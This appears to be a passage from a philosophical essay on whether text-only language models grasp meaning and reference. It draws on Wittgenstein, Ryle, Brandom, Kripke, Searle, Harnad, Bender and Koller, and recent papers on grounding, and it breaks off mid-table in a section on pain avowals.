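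The Hungarian philosopher Kristóf Nyíri defended a more radical view long before large language models existed. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* recounts his 1971 argument that a word's meaning depends on its place in "the totality of possible sentences". In 1989 he added that Sellars and Wittgenstein make it seem unnatural to distinguish syntactic rules, for combining words, from semantic rules, for what words stand for. He thought this undermined John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle's claim that the man has the syntax but lacks the semantics is hard to maintain if there is no separate semantics.

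But the distinction can disappear in two ways. If we ignore entries and departures, only the relations among words remain, and a large corpus records a great many of them. If we include them, as Sellars did, the rules for "father" cover calling "Daddy's home!" when he is home, and a corpus can only describe someone doing so. Nyíri's appeal to Sellars therefore gives text-only systems less than it seems to. The conference paper expects conversations between chatbots and their users to supply the missing social part and "provide the necessary semantics", but they would not help a base model that nobody talks to.

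### Use and usage

In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) contrasts Gubelmann with Ground, who cautiously suggests that we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage". The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had insisted on this distinction in "Ordinary Language" (1953). For Ryle, a usage is a custom or fashion, which can be local or widespread, current or obsolete, while a use is a way of doing something with a word. People can misuse a word, but he thought it made no sense to speak of a "misusage". A corpus gives excellent information about usage, for instance that schoolboys no longer call their fathers "pater".

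In *Use, Usage and Meaning* (Ryle and Findlay, 1961), Ryle contrasts a language, which is a stock of words and constructions, with speech, which is what people do with that stock. He compares the two roughly to capital and trade. Caesar boasted "Vici", meaning "I have conquered", and Ryle imagines a concussed gladiator asking "Vici?" A Latin dictionary need not mention either the boast or the question. Ryle hopes that philosophers who advise us to look at a word's use mean that we should look at what people do with it in speech.

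If a language is like a trader's stock and speech is like trading, as Ryle suggested, then a corpus is like a warehouse full of receipts. Someone who studied enough receipts could work out prices, what people buy together and which shops are in trouble, without buying anything. J. N. Findlay replied that Ryle's idea of a language was too narrow and should include every sentence the rules permit, even if nobody ever utters it. Nyíri's theory requires something like this wider idea. But Findlay also wanted to distinguish a permissible sentence from someone's uttering it to raise a question or express a doubt.

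Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, offer an explanation of why the receipts are so informative. They gave GPT-3 a question from a Covid pandemic survey about whether people had had strange or unfamiliar experiences. It produced an answer about feeling more anxious in general and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A reader would easily take this for a participant's answer, but no one had felt this anxiety or was reporting it.

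Durt and his co-authors explain that people largely use language in common patterns, including clichés, and that much of the meaning of words lies in these patterns. A model of the patterns can therefore produce text that makes sense to people, who fill in missing context as they read. They say that modelling use entails modelling meaning, "even if only in limited and distorted ways", and not just the empty form of language. They also point out that Wittgenstein identified meaning with use only "for a large class of cases", and that by use he meant use in language-games, which is more than statistical relations in a corpus.

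They add that most of the world's languages are unwritten. In those languages, the word for "father" never appears in text.

### Text and situation

Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, separates two things people call context. Co-text is the text around a word. Context in the broad sense also includes who is speaking, what is going on and the world the speakers live in. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. Durt holds that a language model by itself relates words only to their co-text. His broad context is close to what Firth called the context of situation.

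Durt discusses an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has some grasp of the word, because they now connect it with India, reeds and playing music. Manning argues that models also learn meanings this way, by learning networks of connections between words. Durt replies that the explanation helps only people who already understand "oboe" and "India". Someone who knew how "shehnai" relates to thousands of other words, but not what any of them meant, would be like a person who knows all the syntactic relations among the characters in a Chinese book and still can't read it. He adds that even a baby who knows no words already understands something of what the people around her are doing.

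Durt's reply depends heavily on imagining a person in the model's position. A person who worked through such relations by hand would feel that she understood nothing, but her feeling is weak evidence that a network that has extracted their structure understands nothing. His other question, how far co-text can make up for missing context, is more promising. He answers that it can do this remarkably well, because the patterns come from people who had the context.

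Published prose usually includes more of the context needed to understand it than a transcript of speech would, a point Durt could have made more of. Someone in a kitchen can say "He's doing it again" and nod towards the garden, but a novelist has to write who is doing what because her readers can't see the garden. A reviewer who calls a paper insightful and means the opposite usually makes this clear in the next sentence. Writers still leave out whatever they expect every reader to know, so recipe writers don't mention that cooks have hands.

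Beran describes a case in which co-text did not help much. He had coined the phrase "melancholic euphoria" for a quality he heard in certain songs. He gave ChatGPT a Stereolab song as an example and asked for others like it. It described the song as combining upbeat elements with "haunting undertones", and most of its suggestions seemed to him to miss the point. A corpus offers little to copy for a newly coined phrase, so the failure is suggestive. But Beran was the only judge, he gave no friend the same task under the same conditions, and he admits the request was somewhat unfair. He thinks friends bridge such gaps by trusting each other and reaching out, because words alone aren't enough.

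### Assertion as a commitment

The American philosopher Robert Brandom built on Sellars's work. His theory, inferentialism, explains meaning by the inferences people make and hold one another to. On this theory, to assert something is to take on a commitment.

Suppose Jo says "Tom is Ann's father". She has then committed herself to "Ann is Tom's child", and she can't consistently say that Tom never had children. If Lee asks how she knows, she owes him a reason, and a good one entitles her to her claim. Lee may then repeat the claim and send any doubters to Jo. Each of them keeps score of what both have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Their scores can differ. If Lee thinks that Tom is a burglar, he can say that Jo has called a burglar Ann's father, though Jo wouldn't put it that way.

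Much scorekeeping shows up in text. To predict how a written quarrel continues, a model must in effect keep track of who has said what. For example, a retraction or an excuse is likely after "But you told me he had no children!" Base models could therefore learn to track commitments, which is part of inferential grasp. But undertaking a commitment is a matter of participation, because other people must be able to hold the speaker to it.

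Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when a person exchanges messages with a language model, the person does all the scorekeeping. Only people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable for what follows. The model's output has no standing until people take it up, and output that someone reads and rejects has standing only as a rejected move. Fenoglio thinks that greater capability changes none of this, although it makes the asymmetry easier to forget.

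His test is whether a system occupies a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. He says that no behaviour could show that a system had passed, and he leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position. This makes his account of participation clear and explains why no benchmark will settle the matter. His inference that the model "cannot understand" because it doesn't take part is less convincing.

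People can understand a practice without having standing in it. For centuries, English law gave married women very little power to make their own contracts, yet they understood contracts well. Fenoglio could answer that these women gave and asked for reasons in the rest of their lives, whereas a language model has no standing in any practice. That is a real difference, but he would then need to argue that understanding anything requires standing in some practice, and his definition of the test does not include such an argument.

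According to Beran, Abdel-Rahman uses Wittgenstein to criticise Brandom's and Noam Chomsky's objections to AI for an unjustifiably human-centred picture of intelligence. The charge seems fair against Chomsky, who objects that people do not look up the probabilities of words before they speak. How people produce sentences does not settle what else could understand them. The charge is weaker against Brandom, because being answerable for what one says does not require a human brain. A Martian who kept her word and asked us for our reasons would meet his requirement. Text-only systems fall short of it because of their relation to other speakers, not because they aren't human.

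### When a prediction goes wrong

Training scores a model's predictions as better or worse, but this standard differs from the norms for using words correctly, since a large loss need not mean that anyone has misused a word. For example, a model gives "pumpkin" a very low probability after "The father kept his", but the word may be exactly right in a story about a village show.

A misused word can also have a low loss. Many people write "would of" for "would have". Suppose that in a chatty message a model gives "of" a probability of 0.30 after "The father would". If the writer then makes this mistake, the loss is only 1.20, because the model forecast it well. The loss measures how far a text departs from the usage the model has learned, so its size does not show whether anyone has misused a word.

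The loss also doesn't separate two kinds of fault that Ryle distinguishes. "Would of" is a mistake in English. "Tom is Ann's father, so Ann is Tom's aunt" is correct English, but the inference would be wrong in any language. Ryle's own example is that if most men wear coats and most men wear waistcoats, it doesn't follow that most men wear both. (Out of a hundred men, 51 could wear coats and 51 waistcoats, with only two wearing both.) A bad prediction may involve either kind of fault or neither.

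A forecast can still be poor by a standard that engineers set. That standard measures how well the model predicts what writers write, which is not the same as using words correctly. If the model later generates the sentence about Ann the aunt, readers can rightly call the sentence wrong. On Fenoglio's view, the mistake is not the model's, because the model had not committed itself to anything.

Text corpora contain many corrections. Usage guides, teachers and forum users tell people to write "would have" instead of "would of". A model can learn from them which expressions people condemn and which reasons they give, and so acquire an inferential grasp of the norm. But it doesn't get the experience of a pupil who hands in "would of" and gets her own sentence back with a red line through it. Cavell's initiation consists largely of such exchanges.

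### Plus and quus

All this assumes that people's own words come with a definite standard of correctness. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about that. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works as follows:

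x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5

If so, she ought to have said 5. Her past answers fit both functions equally well. She may say that she learned a rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, but the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant something that also changes at 57. Her dispositions don't settle which function she meant either. She has none for numbers too long for her to take in, and some of them are dispositions to make mistakes. They also show only what she would say, and the sceptic asked what she ought to say.

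Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person alone makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Other people are justified in saying she does when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they then rely on her, for instance to give the right change.

A finite corpus of sums also fits plus, quus and infinitely many other functions. A model is an easier case than a person in one respect, because anyone with its weights can run it on 68 + 57 and see its answer. But this shows only how the model is disposed to answer, not which answer would be correct. Kripke observes that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. Designers intend a pocket calculator to add but a base model to predict text, and a good prediction sometimes includes a wrong sum.

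Kripke's puzzle, as a problem about what is inside an individual, is as hard for people as for models. Fenoglio uses it to argue that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to continue, so a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule. But no fact about an isolated person determines the correct way to continue either. Any difference between people and machines must therefore come from the machine's isolation, and the puzzle alone does not establish that the machine is isolated.

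Kripke's solution fits people better than models. We could check a model's sums as we check a pupil's, and if agreement with us were all that mattered, a model that answered well enough would mean addition. But a pupil who learns to add also joins the people whose agreement sets the standard for the next pupil, and text-only training doesn't give a model a place among them. This counts against a model's participation in the practice, but doesn't affect whether it has inferential grasp. Many scholars reject Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and hold that following a rule is an ordinary ability within a custom, which needs no defence against the sceptic. On their view, the puzzle threatens neither people nor models, and the question is again what it takes to belong to a custom.

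Real disputes can leave open whether the word "father" applies. Courts have had to decide whether a man who gave sperm to a friend is the child's father, when earlier uses of the word supported either answer. A model trained on everything people had written before such a case might predict the ruling correctly, and for good reasons. That would be evidence of inferential grasp, but the man would owe maintenance because of the judge's decision, not the model's prediction.

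## The objection that words explained by words never reach the world

Proponents of the grounding objection argue that a system trained only on text can connect words with other words, but that no number of these connections will connect a word to anything in the world. On this view, a model might predict a court's ruling on who a child's father is, and produce good reasons for it, even though its word "father" is about nothing. The objection is older than language models, and its three best-known versions have different conclusions, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

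### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The American philosopher John Searle described his Chinese room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was writing about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask a reader whether he ate it, she will say no, although the story does not say so, and the programs were supposed to manage this too. Searle imagines doing their job by hand. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters by their shapes. The answers he hands out are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not even know that they are answers. He reasons as follows:

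1. The man in the room does everything with the characters that a computer running the program would do.
2. The man does not understand any Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand what he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head, and still not know which word meant "hamburger". This answer, like Durt's comparison with someone who can't read a Chinese book, relies on how things seem to a person doing the machine's work, which is weak evidence.

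Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera. Searle replied that the camera would only send more characters into the room. If he is right, even a robot that has watched many films understands no more than a text-only system does, so we can't use the Chinese room to learn what a text-only system in particular is missing.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question, whether someone could learn Chinese from nothing but a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each character the learner looks up leads only to more characters, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. An English speaker might conceivably get off it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but those scholars had a first language and knew the sorts of things people write about. Harnad's harder case is a learner with no first language.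 The dictionary's explanations help only someone who already knows what some of the characters stand for, and this learner knows none of them, so the learner will never find out what any character stands for.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) contrasts Searle's argument with Harnad's. Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, and he argued against artificial intelligence of every kind. Harnad asked whether symbols could have a meaning that did not depend on somebody interpreting them. He criticized only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem could be solved by connecting a basic set of symbols to what a system's sensors pick up. A system that could tell horses from other animals, and stripes from plain coats, could then learn "zebra" from the words "horse" and "stripes". On this view, a system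 can learn a great deal from text once it has learned its first few words in some other way.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends back the kind of praise that such messages usually got. Then an angry bear comes after her, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus can't help because it doesn't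 know which things in the world "bear" and "stick" stand for.

Behind the story is an argument from definitions. By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable in language, such as marks on paper, bytes or movements of the mouth. By meaning, they mean a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intentions, the meaning relation M is a set of pairs:

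M ⊆ E × I

A corpus contains expressions but not the intentions that go with them. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the two, so they conclude that no system can learn meaning from a corpus alone.

The bear is no longer a good test. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a model released in 2019, and its continuations were useless. But Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Present-day chatbots can also give advice about bears. This is not very surprising, since their training corpora contain wilderness guides, while the octopus had only the conversations of two castaways. It suggests that the octopus failed partly because it had too little text to learn from, not only because it had never seen a stick.

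Bender and Koller predicted that a system without access to intentions would eventually use language differently from people, and each new success makes this prediction look weaker. But no such prediction follows from their argument from definitions. If the octopus sent advice that saved the woman's life, they could still say that she supplied the meaning when she read the message. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch, and most readers will still feel that the octopus means nothing by "coconut".

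No success could refute this argument, so it has to rest on its premises, which are open to question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* relates the dispute to a distinction, which Cavell also draws, between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. A corpus might teach the standing meaning of "stick" without showing what any particular writer meant by it. Writers also often state their intentions ("I was only trying to warn you"). Bender and Koller would answer, correctly, that such sentences are just more form. But Piantadosi and Hill's point about inferring concepts from the writing those concepts shaped applies to intentions too, and how much a learner could recover is partly a mathematical question.

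### What true assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that reads the source code of many programs but never sees one run. They doubted that it could work out what the programs would do, but mentioned the complication that programmers write tests into their code. A programmer who has set x to 3 may add the line "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Programmers generally expect their tests to pass, so these lines reveal something about what the rest of the code means. Ordinary prose contains similar clues, since people tend to write "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" when it is true.

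In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out the most a learner could gain from such assertions. Their learner gets far more information than any corpus would provide, because it can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always receive a true answer.

After some finite number of questions, the learner has to turn each expression e into a representation r(e). A separate procedure, which can't ask any questions, then receives two representations and a context c and says whether the expressions have the same value in c. The learner has emulated the meaning of the language if the procedure is always right:

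e and e′ have the same value in c ⇔ the procedure says yes to r(e), r(e′) and c

The proof of success covers strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums written in digits are an example, because 2+2 equals 4 wherever it appears. To represent an expression, the learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, uses queries to compare each one with the expression, and stops at the first that has the same value. That string's place in the list becomes the representation. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. Two sums get the same number exactly when they are equal. If the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then "2+2" and "3+1" both first match the fifth string and get the number 5, while "2+3" gets the number 6.

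Nothing in this procedure connects the string "4" with four of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept this, and say that if meaning is picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system plainly doesn't have it. They were testing Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system couldn't even imitate the relations among meanings. So their result is about inferential grasp, or one part of it, and doesn't address reference.

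Most languages are not strongly transparent. "She" refers to different women in different sentences, and x may be 3 in one program and 8 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which this makes the learner fail. Each language consists of short programs containing a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is less than M. Every program shows its n, but the learner is not told M, which is the same throughout a language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent leq() and the word True well enough for the procedure to determine where they have the same value.

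Suppose that the learner asks about n = 3, 50 and 1,000, and hears each time that the two have the same value. M could then be 1,001, or it could be infinite:

| n | Value of leq() if M is 1,001 | Value of leq() if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The answers so far are the same for both languages, so the learner forms the same representations for each. The procedure must therefore give the same verdict on n = 1,001 for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. A fourth question, about 1,001, would settle this case but not 1,002. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, it will be wrong about some language in the family.

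An English version compares "There is a number. Five is less than it" with "There is a number. Zero equals one". The second sentences have the same truth value only if the unnamed number is five or smaller. Replacing "five" with larger and larger numbers gives the learner the same problem as before.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- M has no upper limit. If n never went above 999,999, the learner could find out all it needed about M with 20 questions, by halving the range each time.
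- A single mistake counts as failure, even if it concerns a number that nobody will ever write down.
- The learner must stop asking before it sees the context. Otherwise one more question, about that very context, would give it the answer.
- Values depend only on the surrounding text. In English, who "my father" is depends on who is speaking.

Merrill and colleagues think that natural language would probably be harder to emulate than their programs, but they don't claim to have proved it. They compare M to a cryptographic key, since anyone who has it can work out every program in the language. The result is limited as a case against text-only systems, because a programmer who can see and touch the world, but who knows nothing about M except the answers to the same three questions, would also go wrong at 1,001. The theorem would count against learning from text in particular only if the meanings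 of ordinary words depended on similar hidden keys that perception supplies and text doesn't.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two cases in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In the first, ants wandering across the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke is mistaken, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but he has still said something about Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' tracks or Luke's message.

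Luke has no special knowledge of Peano that could explain the difference. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his one substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have been talking about Gödel, and what he said would have been true.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke explains a name's reference by its history. Some people give a person a name, others learn it from them, and later speakers learn it in turn. Such a chain connects Luke's use of "Peano" to Peano. Hilary Putnam added that people defer to experts. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and they believe the same things about both. When one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is still wrong, because by "beech" she means whatever people who know about trees call a beech.

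Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Before the discovery of chemistry, speakers on the two planets could have held all the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet each population was talking about the liquid on its own planet. The two planets' libraries could match word for word and be about different liquids, so text considered purely as a pattern doesn't determine what its words refer to. This helps the grounding objection less than it first seems to, because even for the speakers, what "water" referred to depended on the word's history rather than on their beliefs or the pattern of their text.

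Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's input consists of forms with histories of use, not just forms. These histories can fix what a word refers to even if whoever uses the word has no access to them. To refer to Peano, on this account, a model would need to belong to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. They think the fluency of chatbots is some evidence that chatbots belong to such a community, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

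On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, the chain breaks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke and Putnam showed that a speaker can refer to something she knows little about, but they did not show that she can refer to it without intending to.

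Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this. They agree that ants have no such intention and that Luke does, but they warn against setting the standard too high. Small children refer to things successfully without having any thoughts about speech communities, so the intention must be implicit. They leave open whether a language model could have even that. A model that has learned to predict what writers intend may still have no intentions of its own. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that a model's words refer because its output depends causally on its data having been intelligible, which would make membership in a speech community unnecessary.

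The aardvark example suggests another reading of Kripke's condition. Perhaps it only excludes cases where somebody gives the name a new use, and otherwise a name keeps its reference by default. A base model would then easily meet the condition, but so would a photocopier. That would not be absurd, since a photocopied letter about Peano is about Peano. However, nobody thinks the photocopier is talking about him, so it would be much less interesting that a base model meets the condition.

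Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most of us would accept that he can refer to the mathematician Peano, so the case does show that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy wants to get out, people answer him, and he can ask them what they mean. A base model has none of this while it trains, so it is a less convincing member of the linguistic community than he is.

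A word's history of use also can't settle the reference of a large class of expressions, those that depend on who is speaking, where or when. If a base model generates "My father is ill", the word "father" may well refer to fathers, because it has the right kind of history. But "my father" doesn't refer to any particular man, because "my" needs a speaker, and no history of use can provide one. The same is true of "here", "yesterday" and the "I" in "I promise".

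### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that models lack grounding, or that a new model has it at last, often mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with things in the world | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word with representations of perception and movement | How a dog looks |
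| Relational | A word with other words | "Pet", "furry" |
| Communicative | The understandings of two people in conversation | Both take "the dog" to mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A word with a store of information | A database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem of words being defined only by other words. Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, connects one representation inside the system with another, but does not explain how the representation of a dog's appearance comes to be about dogs. Relational grounding, which is close to conceptual role, also falls short, because many different networks of words could be internally consistent, and something has to determine which of them fits our world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that nobody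 has yet shown that models have it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account from philosophical theories of how a brain state can be about something. Most of these theories require the state to carry information about its object, as smoke carries information about fire, and to have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Evolution favoured some nerve cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

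Text-only models have reasonably good access to information about the world, because what people write depends on how the world is, and patterns in their writing carry information about it. This access is indirect, but most people also learned about enriched uranium indirectly, by hearing or reading about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in a chain of testimony.

The function is harder to find, because next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. So Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that next-token training on text gives a model referential grounding in general, but they tentatively suggest two exceptions. One is a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as matching colour names to the numerical codes that screens use, where an answer can be wrong about the colour. The other is a model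 trained on records of a game such as Othello, where the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board, so the model might acquire the function of representing it.

Their main candidate is a model trained further on human ratings, which commonly favour true answers and so, they think, give it the function of stating facts. Images don't automatically help. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but they conclude that it lacks referential grounding because nothing in its training gives it a function that involves the world. It can select the caption "an apple" for a photograph of one, which is something like recognition, but by their standard it doesn't refer to apples. The same standard implies that a rated chatbot can refer to apples without ever having processed a picture or being able to recognise one, and readers who find this hard to believe may doubt the standard.

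Another difficulty is that raters reward the answers they believe. If all of them thought that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, a chatbot that agreed would get the reward. The training could therefore have given it the function of saying what is true or the function of saying what raters accept, and the second description fits better where the raters are wrong. In reply to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy doesn't matter, since a prey animal may often take fright when no predator is there and still represent predators. But a predator can eat a deer that overlooks it, whatever other deer believe, while the ratings don't penalise a chatbot for an error that all its raters share. Training against automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, may be a better source of the function that Coelho Mollo and Millière need.

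### Whether thought needs senses

All these replies concern reference. David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), rejects the more general assumption that a being without senses could not think. That assumption has a long history in philosophy, including the medieval maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. Chalmers argues that there could be a pure thinker, which has thoughts but has never been able to sense anything. If so, the lack of senses doesn't by itself show that a language model can't think or understand.

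Such a being could most plausibly think about logic, numbers and its own existence. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in a void, unable to see or feel anything, who would still be aware that he existed. A pure thinker could presumably also prove that there is no largest prime number. It is much less clear how it could think about kittens, which it would have to know by description, as whatever stands in certain relations to other things. People who believe that all our concepts started from perception will say that even this description depends on the senses.

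Chalmers's conclusion that thinkers without senses are possible removes an argument against language models. But it gives no reason to believe that a trained network thinks, because we stipulated that the pure thinker does.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a position between Chalmers's and Harnad's. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that none of these requires a body, but that all except prediction require grounding, meaning a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them. A program that worked on the internet, tried things out and saw the consequences could have such a connection. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they define intelligence, but it separates two things that text-only training leaves out, a body and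 the chance to act and see what happens. On their account, only the lack of the second matters.

### What the borrower gets

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models profit from their connection with people and deny that this solves the problem. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults what others have written and interprets it. On the artificial route, the person sends a prompt to a model, which produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets that. The output is sound if the claims that the person reads in it are all among those that reliable human sources would support:

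claims from the model ⊆ claims from the human route

If reliable sources list light, carbon dioxide and water as the inputs to photosynthesis, then the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. Floridi and colleagues would call "light, carbon dioxide and soil" a hallucination, because it includes soil, which makes it unsound.

Their diagram also has an arrow for experience, running directly from people to the world, which the model's route lacks. The people who wrote the corpus had seen snow, picked things up and been held responsible for what they said. A model finds patterns in how they wrote about these experiences. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded, and that inheriting this grounding does not mean possessing it.

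The mathematics doesn't establish this conclusion. Floridi and colleagues left the arrow out of the model's route because they hold that models have no experience of the world, but their opponents would want them to show that such experience is relevant to reference. A person doesn't use that arrow either when she looks up the capital of a country she has never visited. Floridi and colleagues say that she can still draw on reliable documents and a community of people who know. Luke relies on much the same things. If the name "Peano" that he inherited really refers to Peano, then one way to have a reference is to inherit it.

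Floridi and colleagues do allow that a model's states may refer "derivatively", by way of what people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a model's connection to the world passes through people, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree about whether such a connection is the model's own. Floridi and colleagues set a high standard for this, saying that even cameras and robot arms wouldn't supply the missing arrow, because pixels and sensor readings are still representations, not experience. Like Searle's answer about the robot, this makes the objection apply to machines in general, not just those trained only on text.

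In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that reference can pass through language but thinks a chain of uses explains too little. Such a chain may link "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a speaker or a model treats the word as the French capital in one conversation and a town in Texas in the next. Instead of a hook between word and object, Rhee proposes a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction. People build these profiles partly by living in the world. Rhee thinks a model can get only a derivative version, which training extracts from the traces that people's dealings with the world have left in language and stores across many numbers in the network.

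Profiles seem a good description of what lets someone use a name well, but they don't replace the history. Luke's profile of Peano is one false sentence, yet he still refers to Peano. If he had read a biography of Gödel in which a printer had replaced "Gödel" with "Peano" on every page, his profile of Peano would have been rich, but it would have described Gödel. In the terms used here, a profile belongs mostly to inferential grasp. Rhee is right that this is what chatbot users notice and depend on.

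Borrowed reference gives a model something to be right or wrong about. If a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, its sentence crediting him with the incompleteness theorem is false no matter who reads it. If the word refers to nobody, the sentence is only a string of text that a reader could interpret as a false claim. The difference matters to anyone who says that a model has stored a fact or made an error, as engineers do every day.

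Deferring to others gives a speaker little besides reference. Someone who defers to foresters about elms and beeches can refer to each tree but still can't tell them apart. Luke, similarly, can infer hardly anything about Peano. *Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks what we gain from a model's referential grounding if it is not evidence that the model understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière had said from the start that it is not such evidence. They compare a model's states to the cells that respond to edges, which represent edges without understanding anything about them.

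People can also check the words they borrow, and they don't borrow all of them. A woman who calls an elm a beech can ask a forester and look at the leaves, and she learned "bread", "rain" and "mother" partly through direct experience. A text-only system borrows every word. Its words may still refer, because the chain linking the name "Peano" to Peano is no weaker when the system's other words are borrowed too. But the system can never check a word against the thing it names, so if everyone who wrote about beeches made the same mistake, it couldn't find out.

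Cavell's claim requires more than reference. Luke's word refers to Peano, but nobody would say that Luke knows who Peano was. A system could refer to fathers in the same way and know as little about them, although the best models clearly have a far better inferential grasp of fathers than Luke has of Peano. Cavell's daughter was in almost the opposite position to Luke. When she stroked the fur and said "kitty", it was doubtful whether her word referred to kittens yet, but she could spot a real one across a room and hold out her arm to it.

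## Whether one can know what a wish, a pain or love is without having any

When Cavell's daughter learned "kitty", she and her father could both look at the kitten, but nobody can show a child a pain in that way. People use words such as "pain" and "wish" both to express their own states and to describe other people's, and a text-only system may have no such states to express. In section 315 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain". He doesn't answer, but asks whether experience is supposed to teach us the answer and how anyone could decide it.

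### Words in place of cries

Section 244 suggests one way a child might learn the word "pain". She hurts herself and cries, and adults talk to her and teach her exclamations, then sentences such as "My knee hurts". Wittgenstein describes this as teaching the child new pain-behaviour. An imagined objector asks whether he means that "pain" really means crying. Wittgenstein replies that the sentence replaces the crying and does not describe it. Philosophers call first-person utterances like this avowals.

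"I am in pain" and "He is in pain" look like one statement about two people, as "I am in Leeds" and "He is in Leeds" are. Wittgenstein thinks that they work quite differently:

| | "He is in pain" | "I am in pain" |
|---|---|---|
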